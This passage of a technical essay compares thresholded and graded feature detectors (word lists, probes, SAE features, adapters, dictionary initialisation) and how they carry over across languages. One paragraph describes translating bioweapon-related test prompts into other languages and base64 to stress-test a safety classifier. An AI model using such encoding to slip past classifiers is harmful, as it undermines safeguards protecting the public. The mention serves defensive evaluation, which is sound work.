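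Training can make a word list harder to read, though. Suppose a person labels "Rent is due in Sept." as containing a month. The network first outputs 0.12, because "Sept." isn't on the list. One training step of size 0.5 raises the weight of every word in the sentence by 0.44 and the constant from −2 to −1.56. The output is now 0.66, which corrects the miss, but "rent", "is", "due" and "in" now count as weak evidence of a month, just as "Sept." does. More examples would separate "Sept." from the others, but small weights on many unlisted words would probably remain. This loss of readability isn't inevitable, since Jiang and colleagues report that they could often convert a trained network back into regular expressions.

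### A probe as the first step of fine-tuning

A linear probe already has trained weights, which can serve as the starting point for fine-tuning. People often adapt a model to a new task by adding an output layer with random weights and then training the whole model. Let h be the vector that enters this layer, v the layer's weights, p the predicted probability and y the correct label. The first training step pushes h in the direction of

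(y − p)v

If v is random, the push has a random direction and can damage features the model had already learned. If people first train v alone, as a probe, then p is close to y on most examples and the push is small. For a positive example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the push ten times smaller if the length of v stays the same.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared probes with fine-tuning on ten image datasets in which some of the test data differed from the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than a probe alone on test data similar to the training data, but 7 points less accurate on test data that differed. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, by about 1 point on the similar data and 10 points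 on the different data.

This method depends on the graded form because the size of each training update comes from the difference between the label and the probability. The threshold that turns the probability into a yes-or-no answer is used only after training.

### Starting word vectors from a bilingual dictionary

A bilingual dictionary is also yes-or-no, since it either lists two words as translations or doesn't. In *Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Zoph, Yuret and colleagues (2016) tested whether such information makes a better starting point than chance. They trained a model to translate French into English, then trained it further on Uzbek and English. In the standard version, each Uzbek word started with the vector of a random French word. The other version used the vector of a French word with a similar meaning, which the researchers found by estimating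 translation probabilities from Uzbek to English and from English to French.

With the better start, the model reached a perplexity of 25 on the development data after two passes through the training data instead of four. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. But the final perplexities were similar, so training had made up for the random assignment.

Sakajo, Ide and colleagues (2025), in *Dictionaries to the Rescue*, found larger and more lasting differences. They adapted existing models to seven languages by giving each model a new vocabulary of word pieces. They set each new piece's initial vector to an average of the English pieces' vectors, weighted by how often the new piece lined up with each English piece in dictionary entries. For example, a piece that lined up three times with "month" and once with "moon" would start as 0.75 times the vector of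 "month" plus 0.25 times that of "moon".

The researchers compared this with FOCUS, which copies the vectors of word pieces that both vocabularies share and uses a separate set of word vectors to place the remaining pieces near similar ones. Both methods started from the multilingual model XLM-R. The table gives F1 scores for recognising names in text. "Further training" means additional training on text in the new language before the researchers trained the model to recognise names.

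| Language | FOCUS | Dictionary | FOCUS, further training | Dictionary, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 89.3 | 76.0 | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| Japanese | 77.2 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 74.7 |
| Old English | 37.6 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 40.9 |
| Uyghur | 23.0 | 25.1 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Sanskrit | 36.2 | 37.5 | 12.3 | 57.0 |
| Khmer | 19.4 | 36.6 | 12.3 | 58.4 |
| Manchu | 28.0 | 94.7 | 28.0 | 91.4 |

FOCUS did better in German and Japanese, for which text is plentiful. After further training, the dictionary did better in the other five languages. For Uyghur and Sanskrit, the two methods were close at first and differed greatly only after further training. Some of that difference may come from failed training runs. The FOCUS score for Sanskrit fell by 24 points with further training, to 12.33, exactly the score for Khmer.

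The results don't show that a yes-or-no starting point is better than a graded one. Both methods end up with real-valued vectors, and the dictionary method turns its yes-or-no entries into weighted averages before training. The two methods also used different vocabularies and very different amounts of data. For Uyghur, the dictionary had 1,131 entries, while FOCUS used 2.8 million words of text. The dictionary method's main advantage in languages like Uyghur is probably that it needs little text and few shared word pieces.

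Misses also matter for a starting point because a piece without any match receives the vector of the source model's "unknown" token, which carries no specific meaning. Sakajo and colleagues reduce these misses by removing the matched pieces from the vocabulary and matching again, so that the remaining text breaks into shorter pieces. For Japanese, the first round matched only about 60% of the vocabulary. In a version based on the English model RoBERTa, stopping after that round lowered the F1 after further training from 73.6 to 29.7.

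### Starting an adapter from an SAE feature

An SAE feature could in principle serve as the starting point for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people train while the original model stays fixed. The common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. As *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) explains, it replaces a weight matrix W₀ by

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α is a scaling constant, A has only r rows and B only r columns. For an input x, the adapter adds (α/r)BAx to the output.

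Suppose r and α are both 1, A is the row of encoder weights for a month feature, and B is the feature's direction d. The adapter then adds the feature's score times d. Unlike the SAE, it has no threshold. If the score is 8 on "March" and 1 on "lease", and the SAE's threshold is 3, the SAE gives strengths of 5 and 0, but the adapter adds 8d and 1d. The adapter therefore changes the model's activations on almost every token, much as removing a probe's direction does. A standard adapter can start only from this unthresholded score. Using a yes-or-no version, or even the SAE's graded strength, would require adding a function such as a sigmoid or a ReLU inside the adapter.

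Two recent papers combine adapters with SAEs in other ways. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* uses SAEs to analyse adapters after training. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the SAE fixed and trains adapters in the layers after it, so that the model predicts text better from the SAE's reconstructions. Adapters with a larger r reduced the loss more and were still improving after 15 million tokens. This method trains the model to work with the SAE's features, whereas initialisation would use those features to set the starting weights.

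Neither paper starts an adapter from a feature, and none of the experiments with rules, probes and dictionaries compares training the same network from a yes-or-no detector and from a graded version of it. The argument for a graded starting point is therefore based on how gradients work, and how much it helps in practice is unknown.

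## Which form carries over better to other languages?

People have to rebuild a word list for each new language. A feature based on a multilingual model's activations may carry over unchanged, but a threshold set on English text may be too high or too low for the new language.

### Translating a word list

If the twelve month names are translated into French, a list that ignores capital letters will match texts about astronomy, because "mars" is both March and the planet. But French has no problem like "May I help you?", because "mai" isn't a verb. The Russian for March is "март", but "in March" is "в марте" and "5 March" is "5 марта", so the list needs several forms of each name. In Chinese, the word for November, 十一月, contains the word for January, 一月, so a program that doesn't first split the text into words would count two months.

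According to *ReSeTOX* (2023), the toxicity detector ETOX uses word lists and covers 200 languages, while Detoxify, a trained classifier that gives scores between 0 and 1, covers seven. ETOX is also more transparent, but it can't detect toxicity that doesn't depend on particular words.

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) describes two further sources of error. Some terms are toxic only in certain contexts, which causes false alarms, and lists often include only some inflected forms of a word, which causes misses. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) adds that improving short lists will probably require working closely with more native speakers.

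A term's usefulness can also differ between languages. *MuTox* (2024), a study of toxic speech, reports that 59 of the 110 English terms and 110 of the 187 Spanish terms that ETOX detected had a precision above 0.4. "Stupid" and "fool" matched often but were rarely toxic. Recall was spread over many more terms in Spanish than in English, where a few strong swear words accounted for much of it. A short list may therefore miss more in Spanish than in English, even if every translation is correct.

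### Linking words or linking documents

A bilingual dictionary can connect two languages without translating any particular list. *Learning Multilingual Topics from Incomparable Corpora* (Hao and Paul, 2018) compares two ways of doing this in topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. If the topics match across languages, a classifier trained on the topics of English documents can also classify Chinese ones.

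The first method, VOCLINK, uses hard links between words. Two words that the dictionary lists as translations share information about their topics, and a word without an entry shares nothing. The second method, SOFTLINK, uses the same dictionary to link documents. It measures the similarity of two documents as

s = (translation pairs found in the two documents)/(all distinct words in the two documents)

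It then drops the weakest links and rescales the others to add up to 1. Suppose a Chinese document has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 with three English ones, and the cut-off is 60% of the highest value, or 0.18. The first two links stay, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. This makes the model more likely to give the Chinese document a mixture of topics similar to those of the two linked English documents.

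Hao and Paul paired English with Arabic, Spanish, Farsi, Russian and Chinese. SOFTLINK performed about 25% better than VOCLINK in relative terms. SOFTLINK was already at its best with 20% of the dictionary, while VOCLINK improved almost linearly as they added entries. This matters for languages with small dictionaries, such as the 57 languages that had fewer than 1,000 entries in Wiktionary.

A calculation suggests why SOFTLINK needs so few dictionary entries. Suppose a document shares 50 translation pairs with one English document and 10 with another of the same length. With a random fifth of the dictionary, those counts would fall to about 10 and 2. The first English document would still be the better match, and rescaling the weights would cancel the drop. In VOCLINK, four fifths of the words would lose their only link.

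But SOFTLINK also links documents instead of words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soft links. *An Empirical Study on Crosslingual Transfer in Probabilistic Topic Models* (Hao and Paul, 2018), a follow-up by the same researchers on ten languages, suggests that linking documents matters more than making the links soft. It tested C-BILDA, which has hard links between Wikipedia articles on the same subject. When every article had a counterpart in the other language, C-BILDA did better than the other models, including SOFTLINK, in most languages. SOFTLINK's advantage is that it needs only a dictionary, not matching articles.

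The follow-up also shows that a dictionary may cover little of a language. The Amharic articles contained 65,368 distinct words, but the dictionary had only 4,588 entries, enough for at most 7% of them. Part of the reason is that the researchers had no tool for reducing Amharic words to their stems, so each inflected form counted as a separate word.

### Features that several languages share

A multilingual model might remove the need for a dictionary if it represents a concept the same way in every language. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this with grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They used the language models Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for those 23 languages.

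The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept in each language, such as gender in French. They also trained a gated SAE on each model and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe. For the same concept, these sets overlapped by up to 50% across languages, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. At 50%, two sets of 32 share about 21 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was similar in both models, so it doesn't seem to require balanced training data.

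The researchers then removed features from the activations to see whether the probes depended on them. In Llama-3-8B, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so this small group accounted for most of the drop.

A shared feature may not have the same strength in every language. When Brinkmann and colleagues changed the grammar of translations by setting a single feature to an unusual strength, they had to adjust the strength for each concept and language. That could mean the features' scales differ between languages, but it could also reflect differences in how easily the model's output changes.

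### The same sentence in two scripts

To find out whether a feature responds to meaning, researchers need texts that differ only in form. Hindi and Urdu are similar languages with different scripts, but as *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) points out, their vocabularies differ too. Serbian is a better test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without losing information.

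Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, recorded which SAE features of the model Gemma-3-27B fired on the last token of 300 sentences in English, Russian and both scripts of Serbian. The sets of features for an English sentence and a reworded Russian version had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. When only the script of a Serbian sentence changed, the overlap was 0.73.

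Karne then selected features that fired on both the English sentence and the reworded Russian version, and whose labels described a topic or meaning. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
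| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for English. This comparison favours English and Russian, because Karne chose features that fired on those languages. Comparing the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem, and Cyrillic had 1.35 times as many misses as Latin. Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages in a large public collection, and most Serbian text uses Latin letters.

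However, some of these misses may not be errors. Karne checked 60 of them by hand and found that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other cases, the label didn't explain why the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions.

The SAE's built-in thresholds could explain some of the misses. In layer 31, the median active feature scored 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. If a change of language lowered every score by 10%, roughly 12% of these features would switch off, and a 40% drop would switch off half. But Karne counted only whether a feature fired, so the results don't show whether the scores on Serbian text were just below the threshold or far below it.

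*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) seems to contradict the high overlap between scripts. According to Karne's summary, it found that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates a largely different set of features. One possible reason is that models rarely see such text. Another is that the study considered only features that fire on at least 98% of the examples in some language. A feature for Cyrillic letters could meet that condition, but a feature for months almost certainly couldn't.

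### Classifiers trained on English

Gallifant and colleagues trained logistic regressions to recognise toxic messages from the binarised sums of SAE features described earlier, then tested the English classifier on other languages. The table shows the F1 scores for Gemma 2 9B. The last column compares the 20 most important features of the English classifier with those of a classifier trained on the other language.

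| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Difference | Overlap of top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.085 | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.158 | 0.21 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.235 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.264 | 0.06 |

In the text, Gallifant and colleagues give a loss of 15–20% for Spanish, Russian and German. That fits the average of the three, but the individual losses range from 9% of the original score for Russian to 25% for German. The loss for Chinese is 31%. The paper also lists French instead of German among the dataset's languages, although it reports results for German and none for French.

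The losses were smaller where the classifiers relied on more of the same features, but four languages are too few to establish a pattern. Even for Russian, an overlap of 0.24 means only about 8 of the 20 features were the same. Translating the messages into English first made almost no difference.

These experiments don't show whether yes-or-no features carry over better than graded ones. The multilingual tests again compare binarised SAE features with a last-token probe, so the two methods differ in more than whether their values are yes-or-no or graded. The results were also close, with an average F1 in the middle layer of 0.794 for the SAE features and 0.792 for the probe. The appendices compare binarised with graded features for different dictionary sizes and for images, but not for different languages.

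*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports a similar pattern for features from the Qwen language models. The researchers identified toxicity features in English and applied them unchanged to other languages. The features worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The researchers say performance declines with linguistic distance, but the amount of training text could also explain the pattern, since models are trained on far less Amharic than French.

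In their notes on detecting prompts about biological weapons, Bricken and colleagues made one of their test sets harder by converting it into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A classifier based on SAE features had an AUC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for one based on raw activations. The gap was larger than on the original English prompts.

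Both classifiers used real-valued inputs, so this result doesn't show the effect of binarising either. Bricken and colleagues had also trained the SAE on extra biology text, which may have helped it. A high AUC doesn't show that a threshold chosen on English prompts would still work in other languages.

### Why a threshold fails first

Suppose the earlier month detector, with its threshold of 3.15, is used in another language where the average score for texts with a month falls from 4 to 2.5 and nothing else changes. Recall at that threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.26, while the AUC of the raw scores drops only from 0.998 to 0.96.

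Now suppose that all scores fall by 1.5 instead, including those of texts without a month. The table compares the two cases.

| | English | All scores fall by 1.5 | Only scores for months fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with a month | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average score without a month | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| Recall at a threshold of 3.15 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| F1 at a threshold of 3.15 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
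| Threshold with the best F1 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| F1 at that threshold | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

If all scores fall together, the detector is as good as before, and moving the threshold restores the original F1. If only the scores for months fall, the two groups of texts overlap more, and no threshold can fix that. A threshold of 1.65 would bring recall back to 0.80, but in 10,000 texts it would produce about 490 false alarms against 80 correct detections, which is much worse than an AUC of 0.96 suggests.

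The two cases have nearly the same F1 at the old threshold, so the F1 losses that Gallifant and colleagues and *Qwen-Scope* report could come from a misplaced threshold, worse separation, or both. Reporting each language's AUC and its best F1 after moving the threshold would help distinguish these causes.

A threshold can also become too easy to reach in languages where the same content takes more tokens. In Karne's data, the average sentence had 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. If a feature fires on one token in twenty with a strength of 0.6, its expected sum is 0.78 for the English sentence and 1.35 for the Serbian one. With a threshold of 1 on the sum, the feature would tend to count as present only in Serbian. Averaging over tokens instead of summing would avoid this particular problem.

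### Setting a new threshold

Recalibration means choosing a new threshold for each language, which requires graded scores. Lowering an SAE's built-in threshold also requires the scores from before the SAE sets those below the threshold to zero.

The most reliable method is to label texts in the new language and pick the threshold that works best on them. For a rare concept, this takes many labels. If 1% of texts mention a month, a random sample needs about 10,000 texts to include 100 positive examples. Even then, an estimated recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

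Graded scores can reduce this work, because people can label the highest-scoring texts first. In the case where all scores fall by 1.5, only about 760 of 10,000 texts score above 0, and they include 99 of the 100 texts with a month. But labelling only these texts could miss a failure that gives some positive examples very low scores, so people should also check a random sample of the rest.

Another option is to translate labelled English texts and keep their labels. This works only if the translations preserve the meaning and sound natural. When Karne had Claude Opus 4.6 translate reworded English sentences, native speakers accepted 91% of the Russian versions without changes, but only 71% of the Serbian ones. Translations may be worst in the languages where a detector most needs checking.

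Another way to set a threshold, without labels, is to flag the same share of texts as in English. In the example, the English threshold flags 88 of 10,000 texts. Flagging the 88 highest-scoring texts in the new language gives a threshold very close to the best one in both cases in the table. However, this method assumes the concept is equally common in both sets of texts. If all scores fall by 1.5 and only 0.5% of the new texts contain a month, flagging 88 texts would lower the precision from 0.91 to about 0.52.

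*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of linguistic variation between languages and historical periods, uses one shared dictionary of features but a separate threshold for each language. The features come from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that computes a single set of feature strengths from the activations for several languages at once. The researchers calibrated the thresholds separately because one estimated from all the languages together didn't transfer directly to a single language.
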